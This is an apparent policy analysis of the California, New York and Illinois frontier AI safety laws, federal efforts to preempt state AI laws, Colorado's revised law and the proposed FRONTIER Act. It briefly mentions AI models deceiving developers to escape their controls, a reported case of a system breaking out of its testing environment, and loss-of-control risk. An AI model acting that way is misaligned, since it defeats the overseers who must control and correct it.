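The three states that regulate the most capable AI models have passed nearly the same law without instruction from Congress, whereas California, Arizona and Texas set very different rules for robotaxis. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. New York enacted the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December and rewrote it in March 2026. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026.

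### What the laws require

All three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. Only a handful of models have passed that threshold, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The heaviest duties fall on large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

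The laws aim to reduce "catastrophic risk", which they define in almost identical words as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that gave thousands of people slightly wrong medical advice would fall outside the definition.

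Each large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and explain any material change within 30 days. The framework covers ten topics, including how the company identifies dangerous abilities, protects a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and manages risks from using its own models internally. The table compares the laws' main terms. Most entries come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. California's start date comes from the law firm DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

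| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue of a large developer | More than $500 million a year | Same | Same |
| Published safety framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" ten topics | Describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" the same topics | Same wording as California, from 1 January 2028 |
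| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 1 January 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, with special court remedies | None in this law | Yes, without California's special remedies |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
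| Agency that receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Who sues for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

The whistleblower rules differ more than the table shows. In California, an employee who proves that a safety report contributed to their dismissal can win unless the developer shows, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway. The court can also award lawyers' fees. Illinois bans the same retaliation without adding these provisions, though its general whistleblower law still applies. Both states limit the new protection to employees whose work concerns serious safety incidents, so an engineer in another department who noticed a danger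 would have to rely on older laws.

Law firms' summaries of these details are not always reliable. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* presents Illinois's anonymous reporting channel, with its monthly updates to the employee, as an improvement on California's law, but California's statute has almost the same clause. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, gives New York a threshold of 100 casualties and $100 million in computing costs, which comes from the version that the March 2026 amendment replaced.

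All three laws also define a critical safety incident narrowly. A developer would have to report the theft of a model's weights only if it led to death or injury. San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation, describes a similar late change in California as turning an early warning system into post-disaster documentation. That is slightly too strong, because even when nobody has been hurt, developers must report a model that deceives them to escape their controls if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

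### How the same text reached three capitals

California's legislators arrived at SB 53 by cutting back stronger proposals. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2024, he asked a group of experts to recommend a policy, and SB 53 was meant to carry out their advice. Their final report recommended third-party assessment, according to *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, by the policy tracking firm MultiState. *SB 53*, an early analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, shows that the bill then required annual audits from 2030, which gave the new auditing industry time to grow. The committee's September 2025 analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, listed the removal of audits among several changes made to address opponents' concerns.

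New York's legislature passed its own, stricter bill in June 2025. That December, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the whole text with wording nearly identical to California's, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). The American Prospect explains that New York governors can send legislators proposed edits, which both sides must accept. Hochul's power to veto the bill gave her a strong negotiating position.

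The next table shows what the two states gave up. New York's penalty figures come from the law firm Bond, Schoeneck & King.

| Provision | Earlier bill | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| California: maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| California: revenue of a large developer | More than $100 million | More than $500 million |
| California: independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| New York: maximum penalty | $10 million, or $30 million for repeated violations | $1 million, or $3 million for repeated violations |
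| New York: independent audits | Every year | None |
| New York: models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Developer may not release them | No ban |

New York's amended act has no audit clause, and accounts of the earlier requirement differ. The law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes it as an annual duty in the original act, while MultiState mentions it only as part of the bill as first introduced. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) refers to a single audit when a company first became large enough.

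Hochul said the final law created "a unified benchmark" among leading technology states, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Critics instead credit industry pressure, and San Francisco Public Press reports a multimillion-dollar lobbying campaign on both coasts. Both explanations may be true, since companies wanted a single standard, among other things. But the industry did not get everything. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that legislators won a handful of changes that made the California text stricter, and an effort to extend New York's reporting deadline to as many as 15 days failed.

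In February 2026, Illinois Senator Mary Edly-Allen introduced a bill that followed California's law and even included a plan for a public computing cluster, ILCompute, named after California's CalCompute. Representative Daniel Didech had a separate bill that included independent audits. The two then sponsored SB 315 in their respective chambers. The law combines California's structure with annual audits, for which Didech's bill is a likely source. DLA Piper found that where the California and New York laws differed, Illinois legislators generally took the stronger version. They adopted New York's 72-hour deadline and higher penalties, and California's whistleblower protection.

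Several trade associations opposed the audits. A representative of TechNet, a group of technology executives, told legislators that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. But the developers OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, and only five senators voted against it. The two developers' support probably made it harder for other companies to argue that audits were unworkable. The 2028 start date and the fact that most of the text was already law elsewhere may also have helped. New York's legislators had asked for more when only California had a frontier law to copy.

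### OpenAI's response

Crowell & Moring reports that OpenAI released a voluntary governance framework on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, and that it was "expressly designed to align with the requirements of these three states". The text of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* does not support the claim about its design, since it mentions California's law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but not New York's law or Illinois's. OpenAI's 28 May announcement (OpenAI, 2026) mentions the same two. At that point New York's law was seven months from taking effect and the governor of Illinois had not signed SB 315.

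The framework is not really voluntary either, because California has required large developers to publish one since January 2026, and OpenAI states that this document is its framework under that law. It may also meet most of the other two states' requirements, because the ten topics are the same. It is probably weakest on New York's requirement that developers explain "in detail" how they handle each topic.

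OpenAI defines three tiers of dangerous abilities for cyberattacks, three for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and three for loss of control. For example, a model reaches the second tier for weapons if it gives people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The company uses a "holistic judgment" of test results and other evidence to decide whether a model has reached a tier, and it also decides how much remaining risk is acceptable. Most of the tiers for loss of control are still exploratory.

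Some of the promises are easy to check. For example, OpenAI will publish material changes to the framework within 30 days and review the whole document at least every 12 months. But its promise that it "may solicit and obtain" advice from outside experts is not easy to check, because OpenAI would keep it whether it consulted ten experts or none. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) cites almost the same phrase as an example of a commitment that nobody can meaningfully audit.

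OpenAI's newer document is designed to meet "baseline legal requirements", while its older and better-known Preparedness Framework covers practices that may go beyond the law. A state can fine a large developer for breaking its own frontier AI framework, so a cautious company has a reason to put its firmest promises in a different document. OpenAI says it keeps the two separate because the Preparedness Framework uses different definitions and develops along with its research. All three laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever it makes them, including in the Preparedness Framework.

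OpenAI's policy chief has since urged other states to pass laws that mirror one another until Congress adopts a national standard, an approach he calls "reverse federalism" (Lehane, 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*). His essential elements include independent audits, published risk assessments and incident reports. But he warns that further additions could produce "policy creep" and a confusing patchwork, and says states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI has also asked Congress to write the approach of the three state laws into federal law.

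This position would preserve the gains in Illinois while discouraging a fourth state from going much further. Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* quotes a source with a similar complaint about California's law, that a law always meant as a floor would "suddenly become the ceiling". States can ignore the company's advice, but a legislator who wants a stricter bill now has to explain why three large states settled for weaker laws.

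### Stricter copies of a weakened original

The case for a race to the top is fairly strong if the comparison starts with SB 53 as California enacted it. New York kept nearly all of it, shortened the reporting deadline and tripled the penalty for repeat violations, but left out the whistleblower protections. Illinois restored those protections and added audits. It will accept a federal standard in place of its own law only if that standard requires comparable audits, in an attempt to influence any later national rule.

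Crowell & Moring advises developers to run one compliance programme for all three states and to plan for the shortest deadlines. This is how Vogel's California effect works. Frameworks and audit summaries are also public, so customers in Texas can read what companies disclose in Illinois. Dougherty reports that lawmakers estimate the three states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market. Leaving them to avoid the rules would therefore be expensive.

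The race looks less impressive when the laws are compared with the bills legislators first proposed. New York and Illinois can fine a first offender one tenth of what either earlier bill would have allowed. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue, though repeated violations would bring larger fines and bad publicity might cost more still. Illinois did improve on the earlier California bill in one respect, by starting audits in 2028 instead of 2030. Overall, the laws are closer to Magnuson's race to the middle, with some marginal improvements.

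A more basic objection is that companies write the standards that bind them. The California committee's analysis says that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. Suppose developer A promises not to release any model that enables more than 20 per cent of novices to complete a dangerous laboratory task in a test, while developer B sets its limit at 60 per cent. Each then releases a model that enables 40 per cent to do so. Although the two models are equally dangerous, A has broken its framework and may have to pay a penalty, while B has obeyed the law.

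An Illinois auditor would report a material deviation at A and none at B. A could avoid another such report by raising its limit to 60 per cent and publishing a justification. The laws would then have weakened A's promises. At the signing, Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a group that helped shape the Illinois bill, acknowledged that a developer can do everything its framework promises and still release something risky.

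The same weakness affects the dispute over whether audits are too subjective. The NYU Stern Center answers TechNet's objection by saying that auditors only have to compare a company's conduct with its own framework, which needs no agreed standard of safety. That works well for developer A, whose limit is a number, but badly for a company that promises "appropriate" safeguards, because auditors must either accept the company's view of what is appropriate or use their own. The center therefore wants other states to set minimum standards for the frameworks.

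Auditors may also be reluctant to offend their clients. Illinois bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other and prohibits payment that depends on the result. But the developer chooses the auditor and can hire a different one the following year. China's ethics service centres have a similar incentive to please their clients. The developer also removes trade secrets and security details before sending the report to the state, and DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the full version.

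Even with these weaknesses, the laws go further than self-regulation. A developer could once quietly abandon a safety promise, but must now publish the change and justify it. Outsiders can compare frameworks and criticise the weaker ones, and competition for customers or staff might lead B to lower its limit towards A's.

The text of the three laws is very similar. If Dunne's forecast holds, a model's users will get much the same protection in every state, with larger differences between companies. In effect, the states have given developers a vague mandate to manage catastrophic risk, and developers fill in the detail while competing with one another, much as Chinese cities do with Beijing's instructions.

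Enforcement may also cause the three states to diverge. New York's new office can write rules to implement its law and can consider extra reporting requirements, so it could decide how much explanation counts as "in detail". California's attorney general would need a new statute to demand the same. More states may adopt similar laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts that also rely on published frameworks.

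Evidence about the laws' results will take longer. California's emergency services office must publish its first annual summary of incidents in 2027, New York's office in 2028 and the Illinois agency by January 2029. The summaries will combine the incidents and withhold the companies' names, so readers will not be able to tell whether developers with stricter frameworks had fewer incidents.

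## Case study of federal efforts to override state AI laws

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. House Republicans had written the ban, known as the moratorium, to last ten years. Members of both parties and several Republican governors objected to it, citing child safety and states' rights, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump's national AI standard* (2026) reports that supporters then tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill and failed again.

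The moratorium would have removed most state rules without putting a federal rule in their place. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study of earlier technologies, finds that Congress has typically supplied its own rules when it has overridden state laws on a new technology. The Supreme Court has also held that Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless a federal scheme regulates private actors there.

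*Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) lists several senators who have proposed or supported a uniform federal standard since the vote, so the vote was not a rejection of national rules as such. One of these senators, the Tennessee Republican Marsha Blackburn, released a draft bill in March 2026 that would override conflicting state laws.

### What the executive order left open

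President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 tried to achieve part of the override of state AI laws that the Senate had refused to enact. The Federal Register text directs officials to act against "onerous" state laws until a "minimally burdensome" national standard exists, but it defines neither term.

The order calls for a "minimally burdensome" national framework but does not say whose burden counts or what it should be compared with. A rule can burden the company that builds a model, the hospital that buys it or the patient who has to prove that it made a mistake. An official who took the phrase to mean as few duties as possible would object to California's requirement that developers publish a safety framework. Another official could take it to mean the lightest rule that still protects people, and accept the requirement. The order supports the second reading too, because it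 says that the national framework should protect children, prevent censorship, respect copyright and safeguard communities. It does not rank these aims against the goal of American "dominance" in AI.

The order is somewhat more specific about which laws the Commerce Department must list as onerous. The list must include any that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs", or that force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. Officials still have to interpret these descriptions. If a program scores job applicants and a state requires its maker to correct a bias against women, officials have to decide whether the original scores were "truthful". The order suggests that they were, since it says a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination may force models to produce false results.

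It also lists subjects that any legislative proposal should leave to the states: child safety, data centre infrastructure, the states' own purchase and use of AI, and "other topics as shall be determined".

Unlike Beijing's directives to its cities, Trump's order is addressed to federal agencies. The states can learn what it means only by watching which laws the agencies oppose, and the agencies had several ways to oppose them.

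| Tool | Who had to act | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Task force to sue over state AI laws | Justice Department | 30 days |
| Published list of onerous state laws | Commerce Department | 90 days |
| Notice denying some broadband money to states on the list | Commerce Department | 90 days |
| Statement on when federal consumer law overrides state AI laws | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | 90 days |
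| Decision whether to start work on a federal disclosure standard that overrides state ones | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | 90 days after the list |

### The list that did not appear

Only the Justice Department met its deadline, setting up its task force on 9 January 2026. The three 90-day deadlines fell on 11 March, and six weeks later Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported that agencies had missed them all. Commerce's evaluation was still stalled in late May, according to K&L Gates' *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026), and Jung found no list on 22 June. On 29 November Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reviewed a year of federal attempts to override state laws, including an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, but mentioned no published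 list.

Commerce's missing list of state laws delayed most of the other documents. The broadband notice was meant to apply to states with listed laws, and the FCC's deadline starts to run only when Commerce publishes the list. Billions of dollars in broadband funding were potentially at stake, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence (2026), but no state could be ruled ineligible for having a listed law until the list existed.

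Axios attributed the delay partly to the difficulty of writing novel policies that would survive in court. The vague wording probably made this harder. To publish a list, Commerce would have to decide which laws were onerous and defend those decisions state by state. According to Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*, even a finished list could not invalidate any law, and a lawsuit to do so might take months or years.

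On 1 July the FTC's commissioners voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a draft statement that describes a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. The draft's wording is also close to circular, since federal law always prevails over conflicting state law. The contested question is whether a general ban on deceptive business practices conflicts with a state rule against biased AI, which only a court can settle.

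### Colorado's law, before and after

In 2024, Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI. It covered systems that help make "consequential decisions" about people, such as who gets a job, a home, medical treatment or a place at school. It required extensive documentation and assessments of the risk of racial, gender and political bias. Companies that did not take "reasonable" care to protect people from discrimination could be liable. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that this went far beyond existing law. Courts usually find discrimination only after it has happened, and mostly against the employer or landlord, but Colorado placed duties on software developers before anyone had used their products.

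Governor Jared Polis signed the law with reservations. In August 2025 he called a special session to amend it, but legislators could not agree on changes and only postponed its start to 30 June 2026.

On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in federal court to block Colorado's AI law. About two weeks later the Justice Department joined the case, the first time the federal government had moved to invalidate a state AI law. That same day Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement, and three days later the court blocked enforcement entirely. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

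Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, counts this as the task force's first legal victory. That is generous, because the legislature replaced the law before any judge ruled on whether it was constitutional. The Justice Department argued that companies could prevent unequal outcomes only by taking account of race, sex and religion, which would violate the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. That argument did not rely on the phrase "minimally burdensome", and the department could have made it without the executive order.

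The order's effect on Colorado is hard to separate from the state's own doubts about its law. Polis had been trying to weaken the law before the order was issued, and companies had been lobbying against it for two years. The lawsuit probably sped up a retreat that had already begun, and the federal government's support made xAI's case look stronger to a state that would have had to pay to defend the law.

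The replacement drops the general duty of care and the assessments for bias. EPIC said it removes "many important safety and testing requirements". The duties that remain mainly concern information:

- Companies must tell people when an automated system is used to decide something about them.
- Anyone who gets an unfavourable decision must receive an explanation within 30 days, including the system's part in it.
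- People can correct inaccurate personal data and ask for a human to review the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable".
- Developers must tell business customers what their tools are for, their limits and their known risks.

If a hiring program scored women two points lower than equally qualified men, the 2024 law would have required the company to look for this fault before relying on the program. Under the replacement, each rejected woman gets a notice and may ask for a review, but she sees only her own case, where two points might seem insignificant. Someone would have to compare hundreds of decisions to find the pattern, and the new duties do not require this. Developers must disclose known risks, but a company that has not tested for bias may not know of any.

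The phrase "commercially reasonable" is itself a vague mandate. A bank might offer every rejected applicant a human review while a smaller lender offered none, and both could believe they were complying. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until the end of 2029 companies will have a chance to correct violations before they face penalties.

Colorado's 2024 AI law never took effect, so it is a weak example of states learning from experiment, though it is sometimes used as one. Other states watched it and held back. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill, and Texas narrowed its version to ban mainly intentional misuse. But these states learned only how strongly companies would resist, not whether the law's assessments reduced discrimination or what they cost.

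### Pressure on Republican states

Early in 2026, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, proposed an AI Transparency Act that would have required developers of the most capable models to publish public safety and child protection plans. The White House told the state's legislative leaders that it opposed the bill, and supporters dropped it, so the administration did not need to go to court.

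The order listed child protection among the subjects that a federal law should leave to the states, but Fiefia's bill combined it with the kind of disclosure requirement that officials might consider onerous. A legislator could not have told from the order's exceptions whether officials would treat the bill as child protection or as an onerous disclosure rule.

Axios reported that the White House was intervening in Republican-led states to alter AI bills it disliked, and called the result "an ad-hoc, whack-a-mole approach". Such pressure influences politicians who need the president's support, much as a superior's hint influences a Chinese mayor, but it has much less effect in states that his opponents govern. Illinois, for example, passed the strictest frontier law seven months after the order. If pressure works mainly on one party's states, it makes safety rules less consistent across the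 country, because the states that yield will have weaker laws or none while the others keep theirs.

### From a four-page framework to a bill

Meanwhile, the administration had turned back to Congress, the only body that can override state laws broadly. Three proposals followed between March and July 2026. The table compares them with the failed moratorium.

| Proposal | State laws it would override | Federal duties it would create | Position in December 2026 |
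|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most state AI laws, for ten years | None | Dead since the Senate vote |
| White House framework, 20 March 2026 | Laws on developers' liability, and others that impose "undue burdens" | Left mostly to Congress, with no new regulator | A recommendation that Congress has not enacted |
| Draft Great American AI Act, 4 June 2026 | Laws aimed specifically at developing AI models, for three years | Audits of leading developers twice a year, among many others | A discussion draft, partly succeeded by the FRONTIER Act |
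| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), 23 July 2026 | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, with no end date | Published frameworks, annual audits, incident reports, licensed verifiers and emergency orders | Awaiting a House vote, while a sponsor rewrites its preemption clause |

Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) says the four-page March framework would shield developers from lawsuits and avoid requiring licences for the material that companies use to train models. The administration wanted Congress to turn it into law by the end of the year, according to the law firm Proskauer. Its main weakness is the same as the order's, vagueness, since "undue burdens" is no clearer than "onerous". EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

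The 269-page June draft, by the California Republican Jay Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. States would have kept their general laws and their rules on how companies deploy and use AI. Colorado's duties on employers could therefore have survived, but many of its duties on developers probably could not have. Trahan's office told the Washington Examiner that the draft would override a California law requiring companies to publish summaries of their training data (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

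Almost nobody was satisfied with the draft. A House Democratic commission on AI said it could not "serve as the basis for productive dialogue", rejecting it within hours of its release, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The developer Anthropic wanted courts to resolve any ambiguity in favour of the states.

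### What the FRONTIER Act would require

In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part of the draft that dealt with the most capable models as a separate bill with four co-sponsors. One co-sponsor, Indiana Republican Erin Houchin, said that a leading AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

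In several ways, the bill is stricter than the laws it would replace. It defines frontier models and catastrophic risk much as they do, but it requires reports of any unauthorised access to a model's weights, even if nobody is hurt, and of any loss of control of a model. Its penalties can reach $1 million per violation per day, so a violation lasting 30 days could cost $30 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a single violation in California.

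Its most important addition is a regulator with the power to set standards. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks. A federal minimum could stop developers from setting themselves easy limits, which the state laws allow.

The largest developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the government. The test is whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $50 billion and might cause a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes, but if it is 1 in 100, the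 expected loss is $100 billion and the model fails. No verifier can currently measure such a probability to within a factor of ten, so the test is vague enough that two honest verifiers could reach opposite verdicts.

A verifier could lose its licence if it approved a model that later failed. But the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except in cases of wilful misconduct. The threat of losing a licence would therefore have to be their main incentive to assess models carefully.

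The bill also lets the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order could last 45 days and a final order 90 days, with renewals. None of the three states gave its officials that power.

The thresholds would leave some gaps. A "large" developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. A heavily funded start-up with few customers would face federal duties that state laws, which apply only above $500 million in annual revenue, do not impose. For a company that earned $600 million a year but spent only $900 million on AI over three years, the bill might remove state duties without replacing them with a large developer's duties. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so if cheaper training methods produced dangerous models with less computation,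 officials would have to wait for Congress to act.

### What the bill would forbid the states to do

The preemption clause would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" for outside audits, incident reporting or disclosure about catastrophic risk. States would keep their general laws, rules for companies and people who use AI, protections for minors and control over their own purchases.

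The word "new" could cause years of litigation. California's existing statute would remain in force if "new" means obligations a state creates after the bill becomes law, but much of it would be overridden if "new" means obligations beyond the federal ones. Trahan's summary says the clause is aimed at the three state frontier laws, which favours the second meaning, though a sponsor's summary does not bind a court.

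The clause on incident reporting may also reach further than its heading, which refers to frontier AI, because its text covers safety incidents "involving an AI model" of any size. Suppose a small company sells hospitals a diagnostic program that misreads scans and injures patients. The clause could block a state from requiring the company to report those injuries, since that could be a new obligation on an AI developer. The federal duty to report would not apply either, because the program is not a frontier model. The state could still require the hospitals to report, but each would know only about its own patients. A judge might well rely on the heading and uphold the state's rule, but until then the company could refuse to report.

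The bill has moved slowly. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) recorded that it was introduced and referred to two committees on 23 July. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of those 11 had reached the House floor. Any bill not enacted before this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026).

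### The price of many rulebooks

The first argument for one national standard is the cost of complying with different state laws. A company that sells the same program in every state has to find out which laws apply, sort its products into each law's categories and keep separate records. Much of this cost is fixed, so it burdens small firms most. Trump's order makes this point about start-ups, and trade groups add that states define the same terms differently. A program that recommends which patients to see first might count as making a "consequential decision" in one state and as ordinary office software in another.

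The argument is stronger for AI that makes decisions about people than for frontier models, because the three state laws on frontier models share most of their definitions and exempt start-ups from the heaviest duties. Counting state laws also overstates the problem. MultiState's *An Analysis of 2025 State AI Laws & Federal Preemption* (2025) found that only 26 of the laws enacted that year contained broad mandates for private companies. Fu and Phillips-Robins reviewed the 107 AI laws that states passed in 2024 and found that 22 states had banned AI-generated sexual images of children or of people who had not consented, and that 17 had acted on AI in political advertising. Many of the other laws set up study groups or paid for research, and a developer can obey laws of all these kinds at once.

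CCIA, an industry trade association, estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion over roughly a decade. Most of that is extra tax revenue that would follow if companies adopted AI faster and the economy grew more quickly as a result, so the figure should not be read as a total of compliance costs.

The federal government collects about 17 per cent of national output in taxes, so $600 billion of extra revenue would require about $3.5 trillion of extra output, close to 1 per cent of what the country is likely to produce in ten years. State AI laws would have to be reducing output by that much, although most of them impose no broad duties on business. That is possible if states are about to pass many more laws like Colorado's original one, but then the $600 billion estimate depends on a forecast of what legislatures will do, and Colorado's retreat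 is evidence against that forecast.

Removing state laws saves more if nothing replaces them. The FRONTIER Act would bring its own audits, reports and licensed verifiers, so the saving would be only the difference between the costs of complying with state and federal rules, and frontier developers could end up spending more. A budget estimate also leaves out the harm that state laws prevent. A single regulator can still be burdensome. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that critics blame both the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Food and Drug Administration for slowing innovation more than safety requires.

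Defenders of state laws argue that states can act faster than Congress and test different rules. The evidence on speed is good. California's frontier AI law has been in force since January 2026, while Congress has spent the same year on drafts. States can also correct mistakes quickly, and Colorado's revision of its first law is an example if that law was a mistake. The evidence on testing is weaker because a rule has to take effect before anyone can learn from it. Illinois's audit requirement may be the most useful test so far, but the audits start in 2028, and a federal law could end them before they produce results.

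### Floor or ceiling

Suppose three states would on their own choose protection levels of 0, 2 and 5, on a scale where higher is safer. The table compares a federal floor with a single federal standard, which is both a floor and a ceiling.

| Federal rule | State A | State B | State C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Floor at 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| Single standard at 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
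| Floor at 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Single standard at 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

A federal floor never reduces anyone's protection. A single federal standard makes the text the same in every state, but it raises total protection only if it is stricter than the states' average, here about 2.3. A standard weaker than that average leaves people less protected overall than no federal law would. The moratorium would have capped protection at 0.

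The numbers change if companies follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, as Dunne expects frontier developers to do. State C's rule would then protect people in all three states, for a total of 15 with no federal law. A floor at 3 would add nothing while State C kept its law, and a single standard at 3 would cut the total to 9. The floor would still protect people if State C did what Colorado did. But companies worry most about one state's rules applying everywhere, because that state's legislature in effect writes the national rule, and a bad rule would hurt everyone.

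Congress has dealt with this problem before, and Fu and Phillips-Robins describe several solutions.

Congress chose fully uniform rules for aviation after some military and civilian aircraft flying under separate rules collided. The differences between the rules were themselves dangerous. In frontier AI, different state reporting deadlines create extra paperwork but don't cause accidents.

Congress set a single standard for nutrition labels around 1990, after the number of state bills alarmed food companies. State leaders feared weak rules and distant enforcement, so Congress passed tough rules that states could enforce but not change. The FRONTIER Act includes part of this solution by letting state attorneys general opt in to receive reports and sue for penalties. States that did not opt in would rely on federal lawyers, so enforcement could still vary between states even though the law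 is the same.

Congress overrode state rules on car exhaust in 1967 but let California seek permission to keep its own. Manufacturers found two standards manageable, but not more. A similar arrangement for AI would let one state keep experimenting at limited cost to companies, though other states might resent the choice of state.

A weaker federal law can override a strict state one. Less than a month after Vermont's law on genetically modified food took effect in 2016, President Obama signed a much weaker federal requirement that overrode it. The change did little to reduce safety, since most experts thought the food posed no additional risk. Experts have no such consensus about frontier AI, so a weak federal law that barred stricter state rules would be much riskier. Fu and Phillips-Robins think Congress should restrain an outlier state only if its rule is substantively flawed and likely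 to become the national norm.

The strongest argument for federal rules is expertise. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two inspectors at every commercial nuclear site, which few states could afford, and judging whether a model could help build a biological weapon also takes scarce specialists and access to secret information. This supports having a federal regulator for frontier models, but it does not by itself justify banning stricter state rules, because a state can add requirements without repeating the federal experts' work.

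In September 2025, Fu and Phillips-Robins thought that conflict between state rules for developers was plausible but had not happened. Three states have since passed frontier AI laws, which agree on most points. The argument that conflicting rules justify a federal ceiling is therefore still fairly weak, although it would become stronger if a fourth or fifth state adopted different rules.

On 19 November 2026, Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which state laws that protect people more than the federal rule would stand and weaker ones would give way. This would answer the states' main objection, but it needs a way to decide which law protects people more. Suppose the federal rule gave developers 15 days to report any theft of a model's weights, while a state gave them 24 hours but covered only thefts that led to injury. The state law would be stricter on time but narrower in scope.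 If a court compared the laws clause by clause, the state could keep its deadline, and developers would have to follow a combination of the two laws. If courts compared the laws as a whole, judges could disagree about whether the state law should stand.
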